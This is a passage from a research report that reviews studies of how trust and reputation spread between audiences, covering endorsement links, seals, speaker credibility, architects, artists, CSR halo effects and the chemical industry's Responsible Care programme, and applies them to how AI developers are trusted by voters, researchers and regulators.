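Stewart and Zhang (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, ran a similar test, with 114 usable responses, as a pilot for a larger study. People who saw a link rated the companies' interaction 7.59 points higher than people who saw none, but they didn't rate the companies as significantly more similar. Trust in the unknown seller rose with perceived interaction (a coefficient of 0.21, where 0 means no relation) but not with perceived similarity. The better-supported conclusion is therefore that people trust an unknown seller more when they think a trusted organisation does business with it.

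Stewart and Zhang also labelled some links as advertisements and others as partnerships. Almost anyone can buy an advertisement, so it should be poor evidence that the buyer is honest. Participants rated the relationship as closer when the link was labelled a partnership, but only by 1.80 points, and a follow-up experiment found no effect of the label. If voters think about AI evaluators in the same way, a company will benefit nearly as much from the endorsement of an evaluator it pays as from that of an independent one.

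### From two companies to two audiences

In these experiments, one person transfers trust from one organisation to another, whereas an AI developer is one organisation with several audiences. The results still apply if one audience takes the magazine's place. A voter then corresponds to the shopper, researchers who approve of the company correspond to the magazine, and the company corresponds to the unknown seller. For trust to transfer, the voter must already trust the researchers and notice their connection to the company.

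The comparison has an important limit, because the experiments did not vary how much the magazine trusted the seller. Shoppers saw a link between the two and drew their own conclusions, so the experiments show that the appearance of a relationship can be enough to raise trust. An AI company might likewise gain voters' trust by holding a joint workshop with well-known researchers, even if those researchers privately think its safety plan is poor.

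People may also judge closeness differently when the endorser is supposed to be a watchdog. A voter may want an auditor to keep its distance from the company it audits, as Boston residents wanted the ministers who vouched for the police to do, whereas a laptop buyer has no particular reason to want a magazine to keep its distance from a computer seller. Evaluators with permanent, employee-level access to a company would score very high on perceived interaction. Stewart's results suggest that this would help the company, but her shoppers weren't asking whether the magazine was independent.

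The reasons for the first party's trust probably matter too. Stewart suspects trust is harder to transfer when it rests on a calculation of what the trusted party stands to gain or lose, because the calculation may not apply to anyone else. Suppose a Californian official relies on a company to report accidents because the state would fine it for hiding them. A customer in a country with no such law learns little from the official's confidence, even if she thinks the official is honest and well informed.

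### What the endorser stands to lose

The follow-up experiment measured trust in both the linking organisation and the one it linked to. When people perceived a relationship between the two, the less reputable organisation gained trust and the more reputable one lost it. The size of both effects depended on the linking organisation's reputation.

This result is bad for endorsers, because the better-regarded party lost some trust just by being associated with the other, before either had misbehaved. In the worked example with Bayes' rule, researchers who endorsed a company lost credibility only if the company turned out to be bad. The result is one of the outcomes that balance theory allows, in which the shopper resolves the conflict partly by thinking less of the magazine. Distrust also spreads by association in other settings. Stewart cites a study by Henslin in which cab drivers distrusted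 would-be passengers who associated themselves with distrusted neighbourhoods, even when the passengers were elsewhere.

An endorser may have a better reputation than the company with one audience and a worse one with another. AI safety researchers may respect an evaluation group more than the company it works with, while subscribers may know the company well and have never heard of the group. If the online result carries over, the partnership would improve the company's reputation with researchers but hurt it with subscribers, and do the reverse for the evaluators. A company that wants to impress the public would then gain little from working with an obscure evaluator, however rigorous.

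Companies also appear together on lists, such as the list of signatories to the Seoul commitments. In *Links Are Everywhere*, Stewart and Malaga (2003) ran a pilot study of lists with 52 people who were choosing a holiday. Some people saw an invented travel company in a list of well-known names such as Travelocity and Southwest Airlines, some saw it among other invented names, and some saw it alone. Average trust in it was 53.56 after the well-known list, 48.89 alone and 45.57 after the unknown list. How the company was presented had a significant effect overall, but no two of these averages differed significantly. Trust in a well-known travel company did not differ significantly depending on which companies were listed with it.

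Saying that the listed companies worked together, rather than that someone had picked them at random, also made no significant difference. Participants had noticed the description, so they apparently didn't think it important. All this evidence is thin, because the full design split 52 people among ten conditions, or about five in each. If the pattern is real, an obscure AI developer gains trust by signing a pledge beside famous ones, and the famous ones lose little. That gain needn't reflect how the developer behaves, since some of the Seoul signatories missed the deadline for publishing a framework.

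Association with well-regarded people can also make someone look worse by comparison. Psychologists call it assimilation when people judge a thing to be like its surroundings, and contrast when they judge it to be unlike them. Stewart and Malaga (2009), in *Contrast and Assimilation Effects on Consumers’ Trust in Internet Companies*, treat the set of links through which a consumer reaches a company as a context that may bias her later judgement of it. A developer with a mediocre safety record might gain trust by appearing on a list that readers skim, but lose trust if the list ranks its members side by side.

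### Seals of approval

An assurance seal is a logo that a website displays to show that an outside body has approved it. It resembles an auditor's endorsement more closely than a hyperlink does, because the outside body is supposed to have checked something. McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury (2004), in *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals*, point out that earlier studies had tested whether noticing a seal affected trust, not whether displaying one did. That is a weaker test because people who notice a seal may, for instance, be more interested in privacy than people who don't.

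McKnight and colleagues gave 343 students at three American universities a scenario in which the air conditioner in their flat was broken, the landlord had ignored repeated calls, and a friend had seen an advertisement for a legal advice website. Some students also heard that the law firm behind the site ranked among the top 50 in the country. Separately, some heard that the site had a seal from TRUSTe, a privacy certifier, others that it had one from the Association of Trial Lawyers of America, and the rest heard nothing about seals. The students reported how much they trusted the business, used the site to look up the answer to their legal problem, and then reported their trust again. If the site had a seal, it appeared on every page.

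The statement about the firm's ranking raised trust, with coefficients between 0.12 and 0.17 across the two stages. Neither seal had a significant effect at either stage, and most of the small differences after the visit were negative. Most students noticed the seals, since 83 percent of those who had one on their site correctly recalled it. With roughly 115 students for each seal, though, the experiment is better evidence against a large benefit from these two seals than against a small one, because it would probably have missed an effect much smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

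The students' comments help explain the result. Many did not know what the TRUSTe logo meant, and a large number took it as a bad sign, saying that the vendor was only trying to look as though it protected privacy. Students rated their confidence in attorneys at 4.4 out of 7 and their trust in the website at 4.8, so the lawyers' association's seal could add little trust. Other seals have done better. McKnight and colleagues cite work by Lala and colleagues in which WebTrust outperformed a Better Business Bureau seal, and they suggest that only seals backed by high-quality information help.

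The statement that worked was about outside approval, since somebody must have ranked the law firm in the top 50. The result therefore doesn't show that a company should praise itself and ignore outside approval. The students could understand a national ranking without knowing who compiled it, but they couldn't learn anything from TRUSTe's logo without knowing what TRUSTe checks. An AI auditor who wants the public to rely on its verdict would do better to state it in a sentence that a stranger can follow, such as "we tried for six weeks to get help with a pathogen and failed", than to issue a certificate. It would also help to check first whether the public trusts auditors more than it trusts the developer.

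The students' opinion of the site's quality was the best predictor of their trust after the visit. Adding perceived quality to the analysis raised the explained share of variation in trusting beliefs from 12 to 56 percent. Everyone had used the same site apart from the seals, so these were differences of opinion, and students who trusted the business may have rated everything about it generously. Still, the result suggests that an AI company's users may be influenced more by their daily experience of the product than by an evaluator's report on its biological safeguards.

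### Speakers who say the unexpected

A developer that describes its own safety commitments has to overcome the suspicion that it is saying what suits it. Psychologists have long studied this suspicion, mostly by comparing speakers who argue for the position their interests or background would lead people to expect with speakers who argue for the opposite one. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, lists nine such studies, including Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966). In general, audiences rated speakers who went against expectation as more honest, sincere, expert and impartial, and these speakers were significantly more persuasive.

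Wood had worked with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken on an experiment that separated two reasons for suspecting a speaker, his background and his audience. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change slowly and risk ruining the river for good. The description was balanced enough to leave participants neutral. They then read part of a speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who took the environmental side. Some participants learned that he had past ties to industry, or to environmental interests. Some learned that his audience was either workers from the company or a mixture of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

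The speech persuaded people more when the lawyer had an industrial past, and also when he gave it to the company's workers. In the other conditions, participants' objections differed. When his environmental past explained his position, they thought he was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. When sympathetic listeners explained it, they thought he was insincere and telling them what they wanted to hear, which she calls a reporting bias.

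An AI company can face either objection, and each calls for a different response. A legislator may believe that a chief executive is sincere about safety but that years in the industry have warped his judgement. More proof of his sincerity won't help in that case, but support from someone with a different background might. If the legislator instead suspects that the executive talks about danger to worried senators and about growth to investors, the executive can respond by telling investors about the danger too.

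The mayoral speech comes close to the question of several audiences, because participants judged a speaker while he addressed other people. How much they believed him depended on what they knew his listeners wanted. Regulators should therefore find a company's promise to delay a profitable model more convincing if they read it in a letter to shareholders than if the company makes it at a regulatory hearing. This effect isn't a transfer of trust, because participants knew what the workers and environmentalists thought about the river but not whether those groups trusted the lawyer.

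Wood explains the effect with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Under discounting, a listener who can see a motive for a statement is less inclined to attribute it to the facts. Under augmentation, a listener who sees a speaker argue against his own interests concludes that the facts must be strong. The listener first decides why the speaker took the position, then judges from this whether he is biased, and only then may change her mind.

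Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano that included a speaker about whom the audience had no expectations. A speaker who argued as expected was slightly less credible than this one but equally persuasive. This suggests that when speakers in other experiments gained an advantage by arguing against expectation, at least some of it came from the surprise, and that arguing as expected did them little harm. An AI company that makes self-serving claims may therefore lose less than its critics hope, because its audience expected them.

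Some experiments have also failed to produce the predicted effects. Wood thinks the researchers may not always have created the expectations they intended, since few of them asked participants what they expected. In her own experiment, a separate group of 79 students read about the speaker's background and estimated how likely he was to take each position, without seeing what he said. An experiment on AI companies that ask for regulation could use the same check.

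Wood also predicted a limit on augmentation. When a position is very far from the listener's own, she expected the listener to refuse to believe that the facts had led the speaker to it, and to call him biased even if he took a position people wouldn't expect from him. A voter who thinks catastrophic risk from AI is science fiction might react this way to a developer that warns of it. The voter would look for a hidden motive because she has already ruled out the obvious explanation, that the developer has seen something alarming.

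### Bias that an audience can correct for

A source can still be useful when people think it is biased. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) define a source's expertise as the correlation people perceive between its reports and what later turns out to be true. A doctor is an expert in this sense if autopsies often confirm the doctor's diagnoses. They define bias in terms of the average difference people expect between the source's reports and the truth.

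Suppose a company's published risk scores always come out two points lower, on a ten-point scale, than independent testers later find. The scores are biased, but anyone who knows the pattern can add two points and learn a great deal from them. If another company's scores are as likely to be four points too high as four points too low, they are unbiased on average but much less useful. Mehta and Winship think that arguments stop persuading people once their author's self-interest comes out. These examples suggest that an audience with a long enough record of a self-interested developer's accuracy could keep learning from its reports. Most audiences don't have such a record for AI companies, so they have to guess the direction and size of the bias.

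### Who pays attention, and who passes it on

People don't always look closely at a speaker's motives or arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Among students who expected to discuss the topic at a later session, six arguments changed opinions more than two did, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Wood, citing Chaiken's work, assumes that people rely more on easily obtained facts about the speaker when a topic doesn't involve them much. A legislative aide who has to draft a bill on AI testing is like the students who expected a discussion, while most subscribers are less involved. Endorsements should then matter most to the people least involved, although likability is a much less substantial quality than the trust that researchers might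 lend to a company.

An endorsement can also change as it is passed on to a second audience. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974), in *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain*, asked female college students to summarise a speech about legalising marijuana for a discussion partner who seemed to favour or oppose legalisation. Judges who knew nothing of the set-up thought that summaries written for supporters came from a more favourable speech than summaries written for opponents. This difference became clearer as more time passed between hearing the speech and summarising it.

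Something similar could happen to a mixed report on an AI company. An adviser might emphasise the tests the company passed when summarising the report for a legislator friendly to the industry, and the tests it failed when summarising it for a hostile one. Both legislators would believe they were relying on the researchers, although the adviser had picked the findings that matched their existing opinions. An observer who saw the friendly legislator's trust in the company rise after the report would wrongly attribute the rise to the researchers.

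### What a test on AI developers would need

An experimenter could measure transfer directly by keeping an AI company's conduct fixed and varying what participants hear about another audience's opinion of it. All participants could read that a company had delayed a model after a worrying biological test. One group would then learn that researchers who examined the company trusted it more afterwards, another that they trusted it less, and a third would hear nothing about researchers. A further version could attribute the same statement about risk to an executive, an academic, an official or a former employee, to show how much trust depends on the speaker's apparent motive.

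Of these experiments, the one by McKnight and colleagues comes closest to testing this report's question, because it varied an outside body's approval and left the website otherwise unchanged. But it had only one audience, and testing whether approval affects audiences differently takes many more people. An experiment needs about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation at the usual 5 percent significance level. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the effects on, say, voters and business customers, it needs about 780 people in each of four groups.

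### Strangers, single messages and short sessions

Participants in these experiments knew almost none of the people and organisations they judged. Stewart's sellers, the legal advice site and the candidate for mayor had no history, so one link or one fact about the speaker could make up much of what people knew. But many people already have an opinion of large AI developers. In the pilot by Stewart and Malaga, only trust in the unknown travel company seemed to change with the companies it appeared with. The experiments probably overstate how much a single endorsement would help a well-known developer and are a better guide to how much it would help a new one.

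The speakers in these experiments also made their case only once, whereas a developer speaks for years and audiences learn what to expect from it. The first time a company warns that its own product could be dangerous, the warning is surprising and may be persuasive for that reason. By the tenth time, people expect the warning, and on Wood's account it should lose that advantage, even if the company is just as sincere.

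Short experiments can overstate how much distrust of a source limits its influence. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from sources they considered untrustworthy, but over time tended to separate the material from its source and came to accept it. People might similarly come to believe a company's claim that its safeguards work, even if they still distrust the company.

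Nobody in these studies had much to lose. The students with the broken air conditioner didn't act on the legal advice, and Stewart warned in advance that people may overstate their willingness to buy when they aren't spending money. Higher stakes could raise or lower trust. Chaiken's results suggest that people who expect to deal with an issue study the arguments more and pay less attention to who is speaking. But a legislator can't verify a claim about an unreleased model, however much she cares about it, so she may rely on the researchers' opinion more than any shopper relied on a link.

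## Records of organisations judged by several audiences

Boutinot, Ansari and colleagues point out in *Reputational Spillovers* that Walmart has had one reputation among customers and investors and a very different one among its workers and neighbours. Records that follow organisations for years might show whether such reputations eventually affect each other, which a short experiment can't. But nobody controlled what each audience heard, so an analyst needs statistics to tell whether one audience's opinion influenced another's or both reacted to the same conduct.

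### How a record can reveal transfer

Suppose researchers and legislators each rate the same AI companies every year. An analyst can use a regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with each of several factors while the others stay fixed:

legislators' trust this year = *a* + *b* × legislators' trust last year + *c* × researchers' trust last year + *d* × the company's conduct + error.

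The coefficient *c* estimates transfer. Suppose two companies behaved identically and had the same standing with legislators last year, but researchers rated one ten points higher. If *c* is 0.3, legislators will rate that company three points higher this year. The equation includes legislators' own earlier trust because an audience that liked a company last year will probably like it this year, whatever researchers think. It includes conduct because good conduct can impress both audiences separately.

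Conduct is the hardest part to measure, and a poor measure makes trust appear to transfer when it does not. Suppose, as an illustration, that legislators respond only to how careful a company is and ignore researchers. Researchers' ratings reflect the same carefulness, plus random error as large as the real differences between companies. An analyst who uses only researchers' ratings will estimate *c* at 0.5. Adding a measure of conduct with the same amount of error lowers the estimate to 0.33, and adding legislators' earlier trust, if it is equally noisy, lowers it to 0.25. Only an exact measure of conduct would lower it to the true value of zero, because researchers' ratings otherwise contain information about conduct that the other measures miss.

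Timing can also make trust appear to transfer when it doesn't. If researchers read an accident report within a week and legislators read it the following year, researchers' opinions will predict legislators' opinions even if each group is responding only to the report. The analyst can also miss real transfer. If an endorsement persuades legislators within a month, their trust at the end of last year already includes its effect, and *c* measures only the remainder.

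Analysts often add a fixed effect for each company, which means comparing the company with itself at different times. This removes the influence of anything permanent, such as a famous founder or a habit of secrecy, but not the influence of things that change. If a company becomes more careful, both audiences can come to trust it more for that reason, and it can look as if trust carried over from one to the other.

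### Architects, their clients and the critics

Boutinot and colleagues come closest to a long-term test of transfer between audiences. They followed 42 French architecture companies from 1978 to 2008, with 1,117 yearly observations, and measured each company's standing with three audiences over the preceding five years. For peers, they counted articles about the company's work in leading architecture journals, which architects run. For the market, they averaged the number of invitations to compete for a project, most of which come from public authorities. For experts, meaning critics who write for the general public, they counted coverage in *Le Monde*, *Les Echos*, *Le Point* and *Libération*.

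Any of these audiences might influence the other two, so Boutinot and colleagues estimated three equations together. Each equation relates one audience's opinion to the opinions of the other two, the product of those two opinions, the founder's age and sex, the awards the company had won, and a fixed effect for the company. A correlation between clients' and critics' opinions can't show how much each group influences the other, so the method needs a variable for each audience that affects that audience directly and the others only through it. They used the number of architects in France for peers, the culture ministry's budget for clients, and the company's exhibitions for critics.

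All six estimated paths are statistically significant. The table shows how much the second audience's measure changes when the first audience's measure rises by one unit, for a company that has no standing with the third audience. The right-hand column comes from simpler regressions in an appendix.

| Path | Main estimate | Appendix estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Peers to clients | 0.446 | 0.02 |
| Clients to peers | 1.956 | 0.35 |
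| Peers to critics | 0.490 | 0.41 |
| Critics to peers | 0.950 | 0.63 |
| Critics to clients | 0.455 | 0.14 |
| Clients to critics | −3.203 | −0.58 |

Boutinot and colleagues describe these results inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that the reputations help each other "with the exception of market and expert reputations", which suggests that neither of those two helps the other. In the introduction, they write more exactly that success with clients harms a company's standing with critics, and the results table agrees. The table also shows that critics' approval helps with clients, although the text misprints that coefficient with a minus sign. They also write that the harmful effect of success with clients on standing with critics confirms their hypothesis, but that hypothesis had predicted a benefit. Three of their six hypotheses had the right sign. They had expected approval from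 clients and from critics to reduce peers' respect for a company, but found that both increased it.

The harm that commercial success does to a company's standing with critics also depends on what peers think. The coefficient of −3.203 applies to a company with no articles in the architecture journals, and each article reduces the harm by 0.084. For a company with the average of 11.6 articles, the harm is 2.2, and above 38 articles it becomes a benefit. In the appendix regressions, the harm becomes a benefit at about 12 articles, so commercial success makes almost no difference to an average company's standing. In both analyses, commercial success harms the standing of a company without peer support, but the size of the effect for a typical company is unclear.

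The main estimate is also implausibly large. It implies that a company with no peer coverage and five more invitations than another would have 16 fewer units of coverage in the general press, when the average company had 5. One likely reason is that the variables meant to separate the directions of influence are weak. Neither the number of architects nor the number of exhibitions had a detectable effect on the audience it was supposed to influence. The number of architects and the culture budget are also the same for every company in a given year, and they rose almost in step.

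The study also differs from the regression test in measuring all three reputations over the same five years and leaving out each audience's own earlier opinion, so it doesn't show whose opinion changed first. Another difference is that it has no measure of the buildings themselves. Boutinot and colleagues suggest that companies in demand with clients become less inventive, and that critics look for invention. If so, critics were reacting to less inventive buildings, and the negative coefficient reflects a change in the companies' conduct, encouraged by their popularity with clients. Critics' opinion of a company could have fallen just as far even if they hadn't known who its clients were.

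The positive paths have similar problems. A striking building can get an architect into both *L'Architecture d'Aujourd'hui* and *Le Monde* without either publication's journalists reading the other. The two measures that count press articles are the most closely correlated (0.65, against 0.32 for peers and clients and 0.23 for clients and critics), which fits this explanation as well as it fits transfer. Boutinot and colleagues included only companies active for more than 30 years, so the sample would not include an architect whose bad reputation with one audience spread to the others and ended the business.

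### Artists in museums and galleries

Ertug, Yogev and colleagues (2016), in *The Art of Representation*, used far more data, following 58,014 artists who first exhibited between 2001 and 2010, at 7,293 galleries and 5,131 museums. Museums care mainly about artistic quality, and galleries about whether the work will sell. Ertug and colleagues treated winning any of 18 prestigious awards as a sign of a reputation for quality, and appearing on the cover of any of ten art magazines as a sign of a reputation for commercial appeal. They then asked how each reputation affected the odds that an artist would exhibit at a museum or a gallery in a later year. They compared each artist's own record over time, which removed the effect of lasting differences in talent between artists.

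An award multiplied the odds of a museum exhibition by about 170 but had no significant effect on the odds of a gallery exhibition. The difference between the two effects was significant. A magazine cover raised the odds with both audiences, by a factor of about 6.7 for museums and 4 for galleries, but the difference was not significant. Ertug and colleagues had expected covers to help more with galleries. They think the measure failed because magazines also choose cover artists for artistic merit.

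The figure of 170 is very uncertain. Award winners account for only about 35 of the 116,590 yearly observations behind it, and its 95 percent range runs from about 5 to about 6,000. The range for galleries is 0.4 to 5, so an award may help a good deal there too. Ertug and colleagues have good evidence that awards matter more to museums than to galleries, but not that galleries ignore them.

Awards and covers are judgements by juries and editors. Ertug and colleagues also estimated how museums and galleries affected each other, though they had made no prediction about this. Earlier gallery exhibitions raised an artist's chances with museums (a coefficient of 1.15 on a logarithmic scale), and earlier museum exhibitions raised the chances with galleries (1.81), though exhibiting in more countries offset part of the gain in each case. Ertug and colleagues suggest that any exhibition gives the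 other audience some basic information about an unknown artist. If so, one audience would learn from the other without necessarily adopting its trust. The results could also reflect improvement in an artist's work, which would attract both audiences.

These analyses include each audience's own earlier choices, as the regression test requires, but the method distorts the estimated effect of those choices. It takes an artist's total number of successful years as given and models only when they occurred, so more early successes leave fewer for later. This makes the coefficients on earlier exhibitions with the same audience large and negative, so they aren't evidence that museums avoid artists they have shown before. Some of this distortion may also affect the estimates for the other audience.

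Ertug and colleagues also asked whether an audience that has to justify its choices is stricter about mixed signals. Museums answer to governments, foundations, companies and private donors who want different things. The Tate Gallery's 1984 exhibition of work by Hans Haacke caused it problems because the work criticised Mobil Oil, one of its sponsors. A commercial gallery's owners mostly agree that they want to sell art. A museum should therefore find it harder than a commercial gallery to justify choosing an artist who has won a serious award but also shows constantly at commercial galleries.

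The results support this only for the most prominent museums. At the 100 most visited, an award helped less if the artist had exhibited widely at galleries. Roughly each doubling of gallery exhibitions cut the award's multiplier by a factor of six. This discount did not appear at other museums. At the 100 top-ranked galleries, museum exhibitions did not significantly reduce the value of a magazine cover. The difference between top museums and top galleries was significant.

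A related prediction was that an award would help an artist more if they had already exhibited at prestigious museums, because the two signals are consistent. It did, but the estimate implies that one such exhibition multiplies the award's effect by hundreds of millions. That can only mean that there were few winners with this background and nearly all of them succeeded.

Accountability is one of several possible explanations for the pattern. Nobody measured how much any museum had to justify its decisions, and museums also differ from galleries in purpose and funding. The comparison also involves two different signals, an award at museums and a magazine cover at galleries. A better test would follow one kind of signal across many museums that vary in how many sponsors they have.

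### Which qualities each audience looks for

A good reputation can help with a second audience only if it concerns something that audience cares about. In *What Matters to Whom?*, Pirson and Malhotra (2007) surveyed 601 customers, 423 employees, 141 suppliers and 133 investors of four organisations: a Swiss manufacturer, a German logistics company, a branch of an international consultancy and a Swiss public university. Respondents rated the organisation on seven qualities and said how much they trusted it. The table shows how strongly each quality predicted trust when the others were held constant, with 0 meaning no relation. A dash marks a relation that was not statistically significant.

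| Quality | Customers | Suppliers | Employees | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 0.324 | 0.361 | 0.220 | 0.264 |
| Shared values | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.227 |
| Technical competence | 0.195 | 0.185 | – | 0.300 |
| Managerial competence | – | 0.325 | 0.155 | 0.136 |
| Reliability | 0.127 | – | 0.221 | – |
| Benevolence | 0.132 | – | 0.096 | – |
| Transparency | – | – | – | – |

Integrity and shared values were the only qualities that predicted trust in all four groups. Customers cared whether the organisation was good at its work but apparently not whether it was well run, while employees showed the opposite pattern. The investors' figure for managerial competence is borderline. Benevolence and reliability mattered to customers and employees, who deal with the organisation most often.

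If these patterns hold elsewhere, news that a company keeps its word should interest every audience, whereas news that it has excellent engineers may do little to increase its own staff's trust. Mayer and colleagues suggested that people can learn about integrity from third parties, so trust based on integrity seems the most likely to carry over. Shared values also matter to every audience, but audiences have different values. A company that wins over its employees by sharing their ambition to build powerful AI could put off a legislator for the same reason.

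Pirson and Malhotra had expected transparency to matter to investors and suppliers, who see less of the organisation. They suggest that people may not need an organisation to be open if they already think it honest and competent. Transparency may also raise trust by giving people evidence that the organisation is honest. In that case, an analysis that holds perceived honesty fixed will show no effect of transparency, even if publishing more information would have raised trust. The result is therefore a poor reason for an AI developer to publish less.

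The survey asked each person about trust and its supposed causes at the same time, so someone who trusted a company for any reason may have rated it highly on honesty, competence and everything else. The response rate among employees was only 8 to 10 percent at three of the organisations, compared with 63 percent at the manufacturer. Pirson and Malhotra later published the study as *Foundations of Organizational Trust*, which drops reliability from the list of qualities but still finds that the importance of the others varies by group. Neither version tests whether trust carries over from one group to another, because respondents did not learn what other groups thought.

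### Whether a good name softens punishment

In *The relationship between corporate social responsibility and shareholder value*, Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) used share prices to test whether goodwill a company earns in one place protects it when something goes wrong in another. Corporate social responsibility covers what companies do for society or the environment beyond their legal duties. Godfrey and colleagues reasoned that it leads people to think well of a company's motives, and so to judge the company less harshly after a negative event. If so, a responsible company's share price should hold up better after bad news.

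Godfrey and colleagues found that companies got an insurance-like benefit from activities aimed at society at large, but not from those aimed at their trading partners. Perceived self-interest could explain the difference. A company may treat its suppliers well to get better supplies, so even an insincere company would often do so. Helping strangers benefits a company less obviously, so it is better evidence of good motives.

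A share price is an indirect measure of goodwill, because investors have to predict what everyone else will do. The price may hold up because investors forgive the company, or because they expect regulators and customers to do so. Investors also react to conduct itself. Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, found that the share prices of American public companies between 1980 and 2009 rose after news of environmentally responsible behaviour and fell after news of irresponsible behaviour. A responsible company may also have better managers, whose more competent handling of a crisis would support its share price even if nobody felt goodwill towards it.

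Prosecutors do not deal with a company as customers or shareholders, so they provide a cleaner test of the halo effect, in which a good impression on one matter colours judgement on another. Customers might favour a responsible company because they expect better products or want to support its good causes. Prosecutors have neither reason, so any leniency they show should come from the halo effect. Hong and Liskovich (2015), in *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials.

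Socially responsible companies paid about $2 million less in fines for bribery, even though their bribes were not measurably different and they had not cooperated more, which are the factors that should determine a fine. A March 2015 draft by Hong and Liskovich put the difference at $2.5 million, almost half the median fine. They also considered whether the prosecutors had conflicts of interest, but concluded that a halo effect was a more likely explanation.

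Responsible companies might still have paid less because their bribes were less serious in ways the records didn't capture. In *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019) tried to account for this using the number of pages in the legal code of each company's headquarters state. That number can help predict how responsible a company is, but presumably has nothing to do with how serious a particular foreign bribe was. Using only the part of responsibility that the page count predicts, they estimated that sanctions were $14.3 million, or 65 percent, lower for more responsible companies. They based their estimates on a model of bargaining because companies settle nearly all these cases.

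The estimate is about seven times the 2015 working paper's in dollars, but much closer to it as a share of the fine, at 65 percent compared with "almost half". The method fails if long state codes affect fines in some other way. For example, companies in heavily regulated states may have more experienced lawyers who negotiate better settlements.

Even if prosecutors do show a halo effect, that wouldn't show that trust carries over from one audience to another, because a prosecutor could like a company for its environmental programme without knowing what environmentalists think of it. To show that trust carries over, the studies would have to compare companies with equally good records but different standing among other groups.

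Distrust doesn't always spread between audiences either. *Foreign Bribery* found that share prices fell by an average of 5.44 percent on news that a company had paid bribes. Legal costs, fines and other direct penalties averaged 3.27 percent of the company's value. Companies that weren't also charged with fraud suffered no significant loss of reputation. Perhaps customers and suppliers had little to fear from a company that bribed a distant official, whereas fraud suggested that it might cheat them too. If so, a prosecutor's finding of guilt would reduce their trust only when the misconduct suggested a danger to them.

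### The chemical industry's shared promise

Responsible Care, a voluntary programme of the American chemical industry, was closer to an AI safety commitment than any of these records. The industry's trade association launched it in 1989, five years after a chemical disaster killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) attributes the launch to the public's poor opinion of the industry. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) lists the programme's aims as fewer accidents, less pollution, credibility for the industry, and community involvement in decisions.

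Companies acted together because they share a reputation. An accident at one company's plant makes people suspicious of the others, so every company gains if the industry looks responsible. But a company can benefit while leaving the expensive work to others. According to Lenox, the companies with the most to hide may be the most eager to join, members may make less effort once they share the programme's good reputation, and companies outside it may benefit without doing anything.

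King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested two competing predictions about Responsible Care. Supporters of such programmes expected member companies to imitate each other until good environmental practice became normal. Critics expected companies to take advantage of a programme with no explicit penalties. King and Lenox found that opportunism could overcome the pressure to conform even within a powerful industry body, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions.

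That result affects what an outsider should infer from membership. Suppose that 40 percent of careful companies join a programme and 60 percent of careless ones do, because careless companies need the reputation more. An outsider who thinks a company has a 50 percent chance of being careful should lower that to 40 percent after learning that it has joined.

Distrust of an industry can also be the reason a programme exists. Jennifer Nash, in a volume from the National Academies, observes that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government considered unsafe, lacking in self-control or untrustworthy. Anyone comparing industries would therefore find worse reputations among those with codes, and might wrongly conclude that the codes had caused them.

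*Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry responded to the criticism by saying it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verify. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on outsiders who check compliance. He also cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care fulfil its promise. By this account, the researchers' criticism helped the programme more than their endorsement could have.

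### From architects and museums to AI developers

AI researchers resemble the architects' peers in some ways: they understand the technology, many have worked for developers, and they often influence people who can't judge the work themselves. One hypothesis is therefore that researchers' approval helps a developer with customers, and that commercial success hurts a developer most with critics when the developer lacks researchers' support. But architects and critics can walk around a finished building, while researchers mostly judge a promise about systems they haven't seen. Many safety researchers also see their job as criticising developers, which makes them more like the experts in Boutinot and colleagues' study than the peers.

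Regulators might resemble the prominent museums, since they have to defend their decisions to legislators, courts and the press. If so, they would be slower than customers to rely on a developer's good reputation among researchers when other evidence, such as lobbying against safety bills, conflicts with it. But prosecutors are accountable too, and they seem to have let an irrelevant good reputation reduce fines. Both findings could be true if officials are more careful about decisions the press follows than about settlement terms few people read. Nobody has tested this on AI regulators.

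Ertug and colleagues warn that some of their findings may not hold where several audiences adopt the judgements of one particular audience. A legislature that defers to technical experts does this, and a newspaper that asks the same few researchers about every new model might too. Trust could therefore carry over between audiences more strongly for AI developers than in the art market.

An analyst could in principle run the regression test on AI developers, using regular ratings from each audience and a separate measure of conduct, such as whether a company published its test results on time, but the small number of companies would make this difficult. Five years of annual data on the twelve whose frameworks METR compared would provide 60 observations, against 1,117 for the French architects, and several of the companies would have changed their policies, leaders or owners over that period.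 Monthly data would provide more observations, but still on only twelve companies, and a single accident could change every audience's opinion of all of them at once.

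## Polls and expert scorecards of AI developers

AI developers have been rated in a few expert scorecards and many polls, most of them from 2026, whereas the French architects have thirty years of ratings. Comparing the scorecards with the polls shows whether experts and the public hold similar opinions of the same companies.

### Two expert scorecards

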